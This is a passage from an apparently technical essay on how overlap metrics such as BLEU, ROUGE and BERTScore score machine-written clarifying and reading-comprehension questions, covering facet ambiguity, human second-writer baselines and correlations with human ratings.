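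Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present a recent version of the idea in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their system, REVOIR, simulates the user's reply to a question, determines what it would do next, and estimates how well that would serve the user. They show that information gain is a special case in which the system is scored only on its certainty about the user's need.

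The two measures can rank questions differently, as the South Africa example shows. Suppose the system can show one page, and its travel guide includes a good map, so the guide serves two of the four needs. If the system shows the guide without asking anything, half of the users get what they want. If it first asks whether the user wants pictures, three-quarters do: the quarter who say "yes" get pictures, and the guide suits two in three of the others. Asking whether the user wants either pictures or a map gains more bits than asking about pictures alone, but it satisfies only half of the users, because either answer leaves two needs that no single page serves. Asking only about maps also satisfies half, while asking about the population satisfies three-quarters.

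Against the pictures reference, the worthless maps question scores 0.90 on ROUGE-L and the valuable population question scores 0.70.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that maximizes information gain, using ambiguous factual questions and users simulated by a language model. With Llama-3.1-8B and the highest limits on message length, the information-gain version asked 9.1 questions per conversation and REVOIR asked 5.6. REVOIR's answers were still slightly more correct (0.553 against 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the extra questions evidently helped very little.

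### The expected score when several facets are equally good

How much does a good system lose when the reference happens to be about another facet? Let a be its average overlap score when its question and the reference are about the same facet, and b the average when they are about different ones. Say the writer of the reference chooses facet i with probability pᵢ and the system chooses it with probability qᵢ, independently of each other. They choose the same facet with probability Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, so the expected score is

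E = b + (a − b) · Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

If the writer is equally likely to choose any of k facets, the sum is 1/k whatever the system does, and

E = b + (a − b) / k

Suppose a clarifying question scores 0.8 on average when it asks about the same facet of the ambiguity as the reference question, and 0.3 when it asks about a different one. If the system picks a facet at random, its average score is 0.8 with one facet, 0.55 with two, 0.425 with four and about 0.36 with eight, even though its questions are equally useful in each case.

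A low average does not in itself prevent a fair comparison. With equal probabilities, every system has the same chance of matching the reference's facet, so the one with better wording still scores higher in the long run, but by a smaller margin. If two systems differ by 0.1 in a and have the same b, their expected scores with four facets differ by only 0.025, and whether each question happens to match the reference's facet adds a lot of noise.

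A different problem arises when the writers ask about some facets more often than others. Suppose they ask about pictures 55% of the time and about each of the other three facets 15% of the time, while users want all four equally often.

| What the system asks about | Chance of matching the reference's facet | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| always pictures | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| each facet as often as the writers do | 0.37 | 0.485 |
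| all four equally often | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| always the map | 0.15 | 0.375 |

Always asking the question the writers chose most often gives the highest expected score, higher even than imitating their habits exactly. The choice makes no difference to users, because each of these questions gains the same 0.81 bits. Better wording couldn't close the gap for a system that spreads its questions evenly, since its expected score would be only 0.475 even with a = 1.

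Qulac's writers seem to have had favourites. Krasakis and colleagues found that a facet got more "yes" answers when the original query alone already produced good results for it. They suggest this is because the workers took their ideas from the first pages of search engine results, where popular needs are easiest to see. The correlation is weak (0.17), and they add that the bias might even be desirable. For example, if users also want pictures 55% of the time, the pictures question gains 0.99 bits and a question about any other facet gains only 0.61, so it is useful for a system to learn the writers' favourite. Learning it becomes a problem when users have a different favourite, and an overlap score doesn't show whether they do.

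More references would reduce the loss. If r references cover r different facets out of k equally likely ones, and the score keeps the best match, the expected score becomes b + (a − b) · r/k. With four facets, a second reference raises it from 0.425 to 0.55. In *Ask what's missing and what's useful*, Majumder, Rao and colleagues (2021) tested clarifying questions on Amazon products, which had about six references each, and on Ubuntu chats, which had one. Their best model's BLEU-4 score was 18.55 on Amazon and 10.02 on Ubuntu, and its METEOR scores were 18.01 and 11.65. They attribute the gap to the number of references. That is plausible, although product questions and technical chats differ in other ways that could affect the scores.

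### Telling the system which facet to ask about

The test becomes fairer if the system receives the reference's facet along with the query, as in ClariQ-FKw. The question and the reference are then supposed to be about the same facet, so the sum in the formula becomes 1 and the expected score is a. A system that asks about something else has not done the task, so it should lose points.

In 2023 experiments with GPT-2, Wang and colleagues forced one system to include the query's subject ("South Africa") in its questions, and another to include the facet words. On question bodies, the first scored 5.87 on BLEU-4 and 19.39 on METEOR. The second, with their preferred method of choosing among its outputs, scored 18.99 and 43.79. Much of that gap arises because the second system was given the facet that the reference question was about.

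Among systems that all received the facet, the score did reflect a real difference in how much of it they used. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned with the facet in its input used on average only 21% of the facet words in its questions, and its METEOR score on question bodies was 20.14. Adding a written instruction to include the words raised the two figures to 73% and 32.99, and forcing the words in raised them to 99% and 43.79. Part of the increase in METEOR is automatic, since the facet words came from the reference. But the first model's low score also reflects its usual failure to use the facet, which matters to a developer who wants a model to ask about a given facet.

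Outside the test, however, nobody supplies the facet, and Wang and colleagues claim only that such scores measure asking about a given facet. A search engine can extract a list of facets from its result pages, as they suggest, but it still has to decide which one to ask about, whether to combine two, or whether an open question would be better. If the user's intended facet were already clear, the search engine wouldn't need to ask. When the facet is given, overlap scores can therefore test the wording of a question after someone else has chosen what to ask about.

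### Vague answers, mixed needs and effort

The figures in bits also depend on simplifications, some of which favour questions like the references. The open question gains 2 bits only if people answer it fully. If a share v of users reply with something like "just general information", which gives the system no new information, the gain falls to 2 · (1 − v) bits. If more than half of the replies are this vague, the open question does worse than a yes-or-no question about two needs, and above about 59% it also does worse than the pictures question. Suggesting something specific is then a reasonable way to get a clear reply.

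Real answers don't always fit a clean division either. A user planning a trip may want both travel advice and a map, but the four exclusive needs don't allow for both. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), which tests how well language models find a hidden target by asking questions, has a third label, "pass", for candidates to which neither "yes" nor "no" clearly applies. Because answers can be noisy, it rules out no candidates after an answer and instead lowers the probability of those that don't fit. It lowers the "pass" candidates less than those that contradict the answer.

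Reading and answering questions also takes effort. A question that lists ten facets might gain more than three bits of information, but few people would want to hear it from a voice assistant. In REVOIR, users set a budget for how many words they will read and write per message, and longer messages count against a question. The system also evaluates whether to ask at all. When the simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR running on Llama-3.1-8B needed about 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while the information-gain version needed 6.9 for almost the same correctness (0.57 and 0.58). For the South Africa request, it might be best to show some pictures and let the user object, which would leave no question to compare with the reference.

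## What happens when a second person writes the reference

The formula for the expected score used invented values for how closely two good questions match. To get real values, a researcher has to give a second person the same material and instructions that the reference writer had, then score the second person's question as if a model had written it. If both people did the job properly, their questions are about equally good. A sound measure should then score the second person's question at least as high as questions from a model that does the job no better than they did.

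This test needs no ratings of usefulness. The score of one human question against another also stays the same when better models appear.

### Second writers for reading-comprehension questions

Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the test on reading comprehension questions in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*. The writer gets a passage and an answer from it, and writes a question that leads to that answer. Annotators fluent in English did this for 748 test examples from SQuAD, a large dataset of questions about short texts, and for 96 from HotpotQA, where each question has to combine two passages. They also wrote questions for 43 examples from the educational site TED-Ed.

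After finishing a question, each annotator saw the words that the original question had taken from the passage (the "clues") and wrote another question using them. The machine-written questions came from BART-base, a small language model fine-tuned on each dataset's own training questions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Except for the human ratings in the last column, all scores in the table compare a question with the original one on a scale of 0 to 100.

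| Who wrote the question | SQuAD: BLEU-4 | SQuAD: ROUGE-L | HotpotQA: BLEU-4 | HotpotQA: ROUGE-L | HotpotQA: rating, 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New annotators | 12.8 | 37.8 | 14.8 | 34.2 | 5.45 |
| New annotators, with clues | 27.4 | 53.6 | 32.6 | 53.2 | – |
| BART-base | 19.5 | 44.8 | 14.6 | 34.9 | 2.80 |
| BART-base, with clues | 31.9 | 59.9 | 34.3 | 61.4 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.1 | 43.6 | 9.5 | 27.0 | 4.60 |
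| Original authors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.14 |

On SQuAD, the new human questions came last on both scores and on the other three Nguyen and colleagues used: BERTScore, Q-BLEU and BLEURT (a score computed by a trained neural network). Their explanation is that BART-base had learned from SQuAD's training questions and GPT-3.5 had seen ten of them as examples, while the annotators had seen none. The models could have learned how SQuAD questions are typically written, and writing questions that way raises an overlap score.

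Nobody rated the SQuAD questions by hand, so the machines' questions might in principle have been better than the annotators'. The only other evidence is the team's own measure, NACo, in which a language model checks that a question is well formed and then tries to answer it. The annotators scored 74.0 on NACo, GPT-3.5 73.7 and BART-base 73.3. If those scores are roughly right, the seven-point gap in BLEU was between questions of about the same quality.

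The clues had a larger effect than whether a person or a machine wrote the question. The same annotators, writing about the same passages and answers, raised their BLEU-4 score from 12.8 to 27.4 once they knew which words the original author had used. Their NACo score barely changed, from 74.0 to 74.2.

HotpotQA does have human ratings. Three people rated each question from 0 to 2 on whether it was natural, whether it led to the given answer, and whether it required both passages. The new human-written questions had the highest total, slightly above the originals, and BART-base's questions had by far the lowest. Yet BART-base's questions and the new human-written ones had almost the same BLEU-4 score, and GPT-3.5's questions scored much lower than either.

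Many of BART-base's outputs were not questions. One original question asks which talent competition first brought national attention to a co-writer of the song "I Will Not Say Goodbye". An annotator asked which 1988 competition a co-writer of the song had won. BART-base instead produced the statement that the song "is a song written by Chuck Cannon and Vicky". BERTScore gave the statement 54.5 and the annotator's question 49.4. The original question happened to begin with the song's title and "is a song written", a pattern the model had learned to produce.

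The paper's title somewhat obscures how these results differ from the SQuAD ones. On HotpotQA, the new annotators scored higher than BART-base on four of the five overlap measures, although by tiny margins on BLEU-4 and Q-BLEU. On the TED-Ed questions, they scored higher on three of four. The claim that people score below machines therefore rests mainly on SQuAD. HotpotQA also shows that the scores can hardly differ between good questions and broken ones.

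Nguyen and colleagues also built three kinds of bad or weaker questions for HotpotQA, to see whether the scores would separate them from the annotators' questions:

| Candidate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| New human question | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 question that needs only one of the two passages | 0.26 |
| Statement that reuses the reference's words | 0.40 |
| Random question from the training set | 0.10 |

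The random questions scored badly on all five measures, and the statements had the highest average on all five. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to pack the statements with clue words that the annotators had not yet seen. Once the annotators had seen the clues, they reached 0.53, well above the statements. So ROUGE-L doesn't favour statements as such, but a statement with the right words can outscore a good question without them. A developer who looks only at the score can't tell which of the two a model has produced.

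For individual HotpotQA questions, the scores correlated only weakly with the total rating. The Pearson correlation (1 for a perfect straight-line relation, 0 for none) was 0.25 for BLEU-4, 0.27 for ROUGE-L and Q-BLEU, 0.33 for BLEURT and 0.38 for BERTScore. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.67. BLEU-4 correlated most with ratings of whether a question required both passages (0.40) and least with ratings of whether it was natural (0.08). This is probably because a question that needs both passages has to mention things from both, as the reference does, but a fragment or statement can also contain those words without being a natural question.

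NACo, run with GPT-4o, reached 0.80. Its advantage is probably smaller than that suggests, because the raters scored the same three qualities that NACo measures. The team therefore also asked people which question they preferred in 20 pairs where NACo and BERTScore disagreed. People agreed with NACo in 12 cases, but random guessing would do at least that well a quarter of the time.

The reference question still helped when language models rated questions directly. Showing it to GPT-3.5 raised the correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings from 0.63 to 0.74. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the correlation rose only from 0.48 to 0.52. BLEU used the same references and reached 0.25, so much of its weakness must come from how it compares the texts.

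### What a fixed answer changes

Two people's clarifying questions should overlap less than their reading-comprehension questions. Writers of a reading-comprehension question both know the answer, so they ask for the same information and can differ only in how they ask. Someone writing a clarifying question sees only a vague request and also has to choose which facet to ask about. The warning from SQuAD is therefore more serious for datasets such as Qulac, where the two human questions about dinosaurs, for instance, score 0 on BLEU-4 against each other.

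Other differences make the SQuAD result harder to apply. Clarifying questions have stock openings, so two of them can share words even when they ask about different things. SQuAD's fixed answers also let anyone check whether a second writer's question leads to the right answer. Without that check, a second person's clarifying question may be less useful than the first, as the maps question was when the travel guide already included a map. A low score could then be correct, so the test counts against an overlap score only if there is some other reason to think the two questions are about equally useful.

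Nguyen and colleagues' findings should apply most directly when the writer or system receives the facet, as in ClariQ-FKw, because that task is close to the one they studied.

### Two people clarifying the same request

*Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) collects conversations in which someone asks a series of questions about a text and one of them is ambiguous. In a story about a road accident, for example, the user asks "What was everyone doing?", and the human-written clarifying question is "Do you mean before the accident?" For the ambiguous cases in the development and test sets, a second crowd worker on Mechanical Turk wrote another clarifying question.

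On the test set, the second worker's questions scored 21.9 on BLEU-4 with the first worker's questions as references. Their word F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both questions, was 45.3%. The researchers also compared 50 pairs by hand. In 57% of them, both workers asked about the same ambiguity but used different words or a different strategy. Another 17% were identical, and in the remaining 26% the workers asked about different ambiguities.

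If 17% of the whole test set were identical pairs, each with a word F1 of 100%, the other pairs averaged about 34%. Most of those pairs were about the same doubt, so wording must account for a large part of the loss. Even a small difference in wording can lower the score this much. Suppose the second worker had written "Are you asking about before or after the accident?" Both questions would resolve the doubt, but they share only four words, for a word F1 of 53%. The longest run of words they share is "the accident", so BLEU-4 is 0 without smoothing.

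Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned BART on their data. Its best version scored 13.3 on BLEU-4, and when they checked 50 of its questions by hand, 56% were reasonable and helpful. Here the second human writer scores higher than the model on BLEU, as it should be. The different outcome from SQuAD may have to do with the amount of training data. Abg-CoQA has only 994 ambiguous questions, far too few for a model to learn the writers' habits as well as BART-base could on SQuAD. If so, a larger dataset would make it easier for a model to outscore the second human writer on BLEU without asking better questions. The human lead is already small on BLEU-1, which counts only single words, at 40.8 against the model's 38.2.

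The most recent figures are much higher. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) presents ClariEdge, an IBM dataset of about 3,900 conversations, many of which include retrieved documents. Two of the paper's authors each wrote a clarifying question for the same 20 ambiguous requests. Using the method of Guo and colleagues, they measured a word F1 of 0.774 and a BLEU-4 of 0.57 (57 on the usual scale) between the two sets. They found that the paired questions named the same ambiguous thing and the same options, and differed only in phrasing.

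Twenty pairs by two colleagues are a small sample, and ClariEdge's rules for its reference questions probably raise the agreement. With two or three options, the question should list each with a short description or answer. With four to eight, it should just list them, and with more it should be open-ended, as in "Which American poet are you referring to?" The options come from the conversation or the retrieved documents, so both writers see the same names. The paper doesn't say whether the two writers had to follow these rules, but they knew the rules from working on the dataset.

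Two questions that follow the same pattern can overlap heavily even when they name different options. For example, a user asks about "the language that descended from Common Brittonic", and several languages fit. The reference begins "There are many languages that descended from Common Brittonic, such as", lists Welsh, Breton and Cornish, and ends "Which one are you referring to?" Suppose a second writer uses the same pattern but names three other languages, each a single word. With punctuation and list numbers removed, 18 of the 21 words still match. Word F1 is 0.86 and BLEU-4 is 0.72. Both are higher than the averages for the two IBM authors, who agreed on the options in every pair. So 0.57 would be a poor estimate of how well two people agree when they write freely. For their own models, He and colleagues scored the options a question names rather than its wording.

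A fixed format doesn't always produce a high overlap. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) introduced CAmbigNQ, a dataset in which nearly every clarifying question has the form "Which version: A, B, or C?" Human editors corrected drafts by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and left 26.7% of them unchanged. Models trained on the dataset scored only 7.9 on BLEU-4, or 15.4 when given the correct answers to every reading of the request. The options make up most of each question, so the format's fixed wording adds little overlap.

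Options can also have more than one name. For a request about the chairman of the African Union commission, the reference was "Which chairman: 4th, 3rd, or 2nd?" and a model wrote "Which chairman: 2017 or 2012?", using the years the fourth and third chairmen took office. The model left out the second chairman but identified the other two correctly, and it gets no credit for either. The researchers warn that their reference is only one of many possible questions, and they trust comparisons between systems more than the absolute scores.

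A model can score higher than a human by learning how a dataset's writers usually phrase things, as BART-base did on SQuAD. Human scores also vary between datasets. A BLEU-4 of 22 would match a second crowd worker on Abg-CoQA but fall far short of a second author on ClariEdge, so a developer needs a human score from the same dataset to interpret a model's score.

### Using several references

If one reference is too narrow, an obvious remedy is to use more. The cheapest way is to have a language model paraphrase the existing one. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write nine versions of each HotpotQA reference, and gave every candidate the best of its ten scores. The correlation with human ratings rose a little for most measures:

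| | One reference | With nine paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Q-BLEU | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| BLEURT | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Paraphrases of the reference can raise the score of a good question that uses different words, but they don't lower the score of a statement that repeats the reference. Such statements were the main problem with BART-base's output. Because paraphrases keep to the reference's subject, they might help with the 57% of pairs in Abg-CoQA that express the same doubt differently, but not with the 26% that are about different ambiguities.

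For those cases, other people have to write the additional references. ClariQ-FKw already has several reference questions for a typical query, but stores each as a separate test item. A researcher could instead compare a candidate with all of a query's questions and keep the best score. In the dinosaur example, a system that asks about pictures would then score well even if the test item's own question was about a web page. If the questions cover every facet, a system no longer loses points for choosing a different facet from the one in the test item.

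Taking the best score across several references no longer tests whether a system can ask about a particular facet, so it suits systems that see only the query. Poor references also do more harm. A model that made the same mistake as the writer of the Rocky Mountain News question would get full marks however good the other references are, so somebody would have to remove such questions first. Adding references can raise the best score but never lower it, so results are comparable only between systems scored against the same set.

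BLEU usually pools the references instead of scoring against each one separately, so a nonsensical mix of two questions can score higher than it would against either reference alone. Suppose the South Africa question about pictures has a second reference, "do you want to know the population of South Africa". The first half of the candidate "would you like to see some population of South Africa" matches one reference, and the second half matches the other. Its pooled BLEU-4 is 0.79, while its best score against a single reference is 0.66. When the references are about different facets, it is safer to compute BLEU against each and take the highest score.

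The same data could provide a human baseline for ClariQ or Qulac. A researcher would hold out one human question, score it against the query's remaining questions, and repeat this for every question. They would also have to score each machine question against the same reduced set, because the full set would give it one more chance of a match. The result would probably understate how well people agree, because each worker wrote six questions per topic to cover different facets and the annotators then marked the duplicates. Comparing only questions about the same facet would be fairer, although some facets may have just one question.

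Taking the best match has another weakness when a system writes several questions for one request. Three paraphrases of the same question can all match one reference and get a high average, even though they ignore every other facet. Ray Chowdhury, Mahata and Caragea (2022), in *On the Evaluation of Answer-Agnostic Paragraph-level Multi-Question Generation*, describe this problem for reading-comprehension questions and propose matching the two sets one to one. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning workers to jobs, finds the pairs with the highest total score S. With m generated questions and n references, precision is S/m and recall is S/n. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

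Set score = 2 · S / (m + n)

In their worked example, a model wrote four questions about a text on an earthquake in China, for which there were six references. The METEOR scores of the matched pairs were 48.83, 18.19, 16.46 and 9.33, which add up to 92.81. The plain average is 23.20, but the set score is 18.56 because two references have no partner. The lowest score comes from a forced pairing of a question about a policy that left families without their only child with one about why schools collapsed. The method pairs as many questions as it can, and even unrelated ones score a few points for shared words like "many".

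The method also assumes that the references are the ideal set in the ideal number. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues admit this may not hold, and for clarifying questions it often won't. A typical ClariQ-FKw query has eight or nine references, but a TREC topic has only about four facets. With nine references, a system that wrote one perfect question for each of four facets, each matching a reference word for word, would score 2 · 4 / 13, or 0.62. Most systems ask one question at a time, and a perfect one would score 2 / 10, or 0.2, because the formula counts the other eight questions as missing even though the system had no reason to ask them. For a single question, it makes more sense to use the best match.

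## How overlap scores correlate with human ratings of single questions

Even with several references, a question with a higher score isn't necessarily better. Researchers can test how well the scores reflect quality by having people rate a sample of questions and correlating the ratings with the scores.

### From ratings to a coefficient

The sampled questions usually come from one or more models, and two or three people rate each question on a short scale, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 5. They may rate overall usefulness or something narrower, such as grammar, relevance or answerability (whether the question contains what a reader needs to answer it). The researcher averages the ratings for each question, scores its overlap with the reference question, and correlates the overlap scores with the average ratings.

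With x for the overlap scores, y for the ratings, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, Pearson's r is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks, which limits the influence of a few extreme values. Kendall's τ compares the questions in pairs. It is the share of pairs that the score and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the question with the higher score therefore also has the higher rating in (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs. If scores and ratings jointly follow a bell curve, Pearson's r gives the same share as ½ + arcsin(r)/π:

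| Pearson's r | Variation in ratings that the score accounts for | Chance that the higher-scoring of two questions is the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

At r = 0.3, a developer who always picks the higher-scoring of two questions gets the better one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This rises to 67% when the scores are two standard deviations apart. Choosing from a larger pool also helps a little. The top-scoring of ten candidates would on average be 0.46 standard deviations better than a random one, compared with 1.54 if scores correlated perfectly with human ratings.

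These correlations may overstate how well the score separates two candidate questions for the same request, which is the choice a developer has to make. They are usually computed over questions about many different texts or requests. If some requests make it easy both to ask a good question and to match the reference, the correlation will be higher across requests than within a single one.

### ROUGE against the query instead of a gold question

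Nguyen and colleagues' HotpotQA study and the four other studies of generated questions described below report how overlap scores correlate with human ratings, but for questions about texts, films or images. None used clarifying questions, so they are only indirect evidence about Qulac and ClariQ. A direct test wouldn't be hard, because Wang and colleagues have already collected human grades for generated questions and scored generated questions against the references in ClariQ-FKw. If all 425 evaluation items had both a human grade and an overlap score, an r of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.38.

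Rahmani and colleagues correlated ROUGE with the usefulness of clarifying questions in the two Bing datasets MIMICS and MIMICS-Duo. They used ROUGE to measure how relevant a clarifying question is to the user's query, with the query as the reference, so their results aren't evidence about overlap with gold questions. Precision here is the share of the question's words that occur in the query, and recall is the share of the query's words that occur in the question.

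Usefulness correlated positively with precision and negatively with recall. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that a useful question addresses a specific aspect of the query, and that questions covering more of the query tend to be too general. For the query "computer programming", for example, "Are you interested in computer programming?" has a recall of 1 but adds nothing, while "Are you looking for programming courses?" has a recall of 0.5 but is more helpful.

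The results for question templates fit this explanation less well. "What would you like to know about", followed by the whole query, has full recall, and 94% of its labels in MIMICS are "good". "Who are you shopping for?" usually repeats nothing from the query, and only 57% of its labels are "good". The 1,034 labelled pairs in MIMICS-Duo also contain only 22 different clarifying questions. In any case, both signs concern overlap with the request, and a candidate can repeat the whole request and still have little in common with the gold question.

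### Machine-written questions about texts

*RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) reports human ratings of 600 questions that two models wrote from a passage and a given answer. The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each: SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MS MARCO (only questions with long, descriptive answers). Three fluent English speakers rated grammar and answerability from 1 to 3 and relevance as 1 or 2, and they agreed closely. Each question had one reference.

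| Pearson correlation with answerability | SQuAD | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

All the coefficients are positive, so the scores contain some information about answerability. But with 200 questions per dataset, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for BLEU-4 runs from 0.12 to 0.38 on SQuAD and from 0.28 to 0.52 on Natural Questions. Kendall's τ for BLEU-4 was 0.22, 0.40 and 0.21, so the better question had the higher score in roughly 61%, 70% and 61% of pairs. BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of words, did no better than ROUGE-L on SQuAD and Natural Questions.

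BLEU-4 correlated with relevance to the given answer at 0.21, 0.39 and 0.10. It correlated with grammar at 0.13 on SQuAD, the only dataset where the team tested grammar.

The paper's own measure, RQUGE, uses no reference question. One model answers the candidate question from the passage, and another grades that answer against the intended one. Its correlations with answerability were 0.69, 0.78 and 0.40. Part of this advantage comes from how answerability was defined, because raters also had to judge whether the question was consistent with the intended answer. A clarifying question has no intended answer, so RQUGE can't score one without changes.

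A second experiment in the paper is closer to the choice a developer faces, because it compares candidate questions for the same passage. For 250 SQuAD passages, Mohammadshahi and colleagues took the generator's five most probable questions and used RQUGE to choose among them. Annotators rated the chosen questions 7.5% higher on average than the questions the generator had ranked as most probable, but the chosen questions had lower average BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore results.

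In one example, the reference question is "Where did Harold II die?" The generator's first choice was "When was King Harold II killed?", which asks for a date instead of a place. Out of 50 candidates, RQUGE gave the highest score to "Where did Duke William II of Normandy kill King Harold II?" The human rating rose from 1 to 2, but BLEU-4 fell from 14.5 to 10.1, so a developer relying on BLEU would have rejected the improvement.

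### Deliberately damaged questions

*Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* (Nema and Khapra, 2018), which introduced Q-BLEU, reports the weakest correlations. Nema and Khapra took 1,000 human-written questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD, WikiMovies (questions that a film database can answer) and VQA (questions about images). They damaged each question by removing its function words, names or content words, or by changing its question word, such as from "who" to "what". Two computer science graduates then rated each question's answerability from 1 to 5, and the original question served as the reference.

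| Pearson correlation with answerability | SQuAD | WikiMovies | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.04 |

None of BLEU-4's correlations with the human ratings differs significantly from zero. Disagreement between the raters doesn't explain this, because their ratings correlated at 0.82 or more in every dataset. With that much agreement, a perfect measure could have reached a correlation of about 0.95.

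The kinds of damage done to the questions explain this. One film question became "what films Ralf Harolde appear?", and the raters gave it 0.97 on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. It shares no run of four words with the original, so its BLEU-4 is 0 without smoothing. A SQuAD question about the inventor Nikola Tesla, with his name removed, became "When did begin working for the Continental Edison Company?" The raters gave it 0.10, but its BLEU-4 is 0.72. Average scores followed the same pattern when Nema and Khapra damaged SQuAD's training questions in the same ways. Questions without function words scored 24.2 on BLEU-4, and those without names scored 77.0.

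Few models write questions with all the function words missing, so these correlations give little evidence of how well BLEU scores ordinary output. Nema and Khapra considered using real output, but their annotators found 200 questions from an existing system so poor that it would have been hard to work out which words mattered. Nema and Khapra also hid the text or image from the raters, who would otherwise have filled in the missing information themselves. But a user who reads a clarifying question has just typed the request and can fill in much of what is missing. For example, "Which pictures?" would be clear enough to someone who has just asked about South Africa.

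Nema and Khapra addressed this by using 300 of the ratings to learn how much weight to give each type of word. On the remaining questions, Q-BLEU-4 correlated with answerability at 0.23 for SQuAD, 0.83 for WikiMovies and 0.37 for VQA. The best weights varied a lot with the type of question. In the version based on BLEU-1, names had a weight of 0.55 for film questions and 0.04 for image questions. Anyone using the method for clarifying questions would therefore have to collect ratings of such questions first.

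Mohammadshahi and colleagues tested subtler errors, closer to those a fluent model might make. They automatically produced 1,250 paraphrases of SQuAD questions and 1,250 corrupted versions, which added a "not", changed the gender of a pronoun or swapped one name for another. For example, a question about how many people the plague killed in Italy became one about Prussia. They then measured how often a randomly chosen paraphrase scored higher than a randomly chosen corrupted question. The rate was 24% for BLEU-4, 13% for both ROUGE-L and METEOR, and 41% for BERTScore, compared with 50% for guessing.

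The test is designed to be hard for overlap scores to pass, because each corruption changes very little and each paraphrase is meant to change the wording. But a clarifying question about the wrong facet can also be worded almost the same as the reference, as the maps question was, which makes it similar to a corruption that swaps a name.

### The strong correlation for questions about images

Mostafazadeh, Misra and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Natural Questions About an Image*, came to the opposite conclusion and recommended BLEU. The task was to ask a natural question that could start a conversation about a photo. For a picture of a motorcycle accident, one of the human questions was "Was anyone injured in the crash?" They collected five such questions for each of 15,000 images and used them all as references. Three crowd workers rated the candidates from 1 to 3, and saw different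 systems' questions for an image together to keep their ratings consistent.

BLEU's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.915. Spearman's ρ was much lower, at 0.67, and Kendall's τ was 0.51. A variant called ΔBLEU, which gives more weight to references that people rated highly, had the same Pearson correlation and slightly higher rank correlations (ρ = 0.70, τ = 0.56). Mostafazadeh and colleagues preferred ΔBLEU as the main measure and recommended plain BLEU when nobody has rated the references.

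The paper doesn't state whether each data point is a single question or a system's average, but its p-values imply about 66 points. That is far too few for single questions, since the test sets contain 3,750 images. It would fit 22 systems with one average for each of the three image collections. If the points are system averages, the 0.915 isn't a correlation across single questions and can't be compared directly with the 0.26 for SQuAD.

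The published averages also help explain why Pearson's r is so high. The 36 averages cover ten machine systems and two sets of human questions on each collection. The machines scored between 6 and 19 on BLEU, while the human questions scored between 84 and 87, probably because they came from the same five questions that served as references.

| Averages included | Pearson correlation of BLEU with ratings |
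|---|---|
| all 36 | 0.88 |
| the 30 machine averages | 0.65 |
| machines on COCO images only | 0.53 |
| machines on Flickr images only | 0.54 |
| machines on Bing images only | −0.16 |

Much of the correlation therefore comes from the gap between people and machines, which is obvious without BLEU. Some of the rest comes from differences between the image collections, because the COCO images produced both higher BLEU scores and higher ratings. On the Bing images, the machine with the highest BLEU score (12.3) had the lowest human rating (1.35). Ten systems are a small sample, and several are near-duplicates, so the last three figures are rough. The two figures of 0.5 are still evidence for BLEU, because they come from comparing machines on the same images.

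### Questions that ask for new information

In *Ask to Learn*, Scialom and Staiano (2019) trained models to write "curiosity-driven" questions, which follow from a text but ask for information it doesn't contain. These are the questions closest in purpose to clarifying questions. For each of 50 texts, three professional English speakers rated the reference question and the questions from four models on a scale of 1 to 5. BLEU had a positive rank correlation with ratings of relevance, answerability and soundness (whether the question makes sense).

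Relevance and soundness both matter for clarifying questions, so this counts in BLEU's favour. Answerability is less clearly a virtue, because the raters judged whether the context answers the question, and a curious question should ask for something new. The paper also does not specify whether the correlations include the reference questions, which would match themselves perfectly. People rated the references far above the models' questions, at 3.9 against at most 2.7 for relevance and 4.5 against at most 3.2 for soundness. If the references were included, they would have raised the correlations, as the human questions about images did.

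On SQuAD, Nema and Khapra found correlations of 0.167 for BLEU-1 and 0.065 for BLEU-4. Scialom and Staiano cite these results to show what size of correlation is normal, but they mistakenly give 0.258 and 0.233, which are the correlations for Q-BLEU.

### Why the coefficients differ so much

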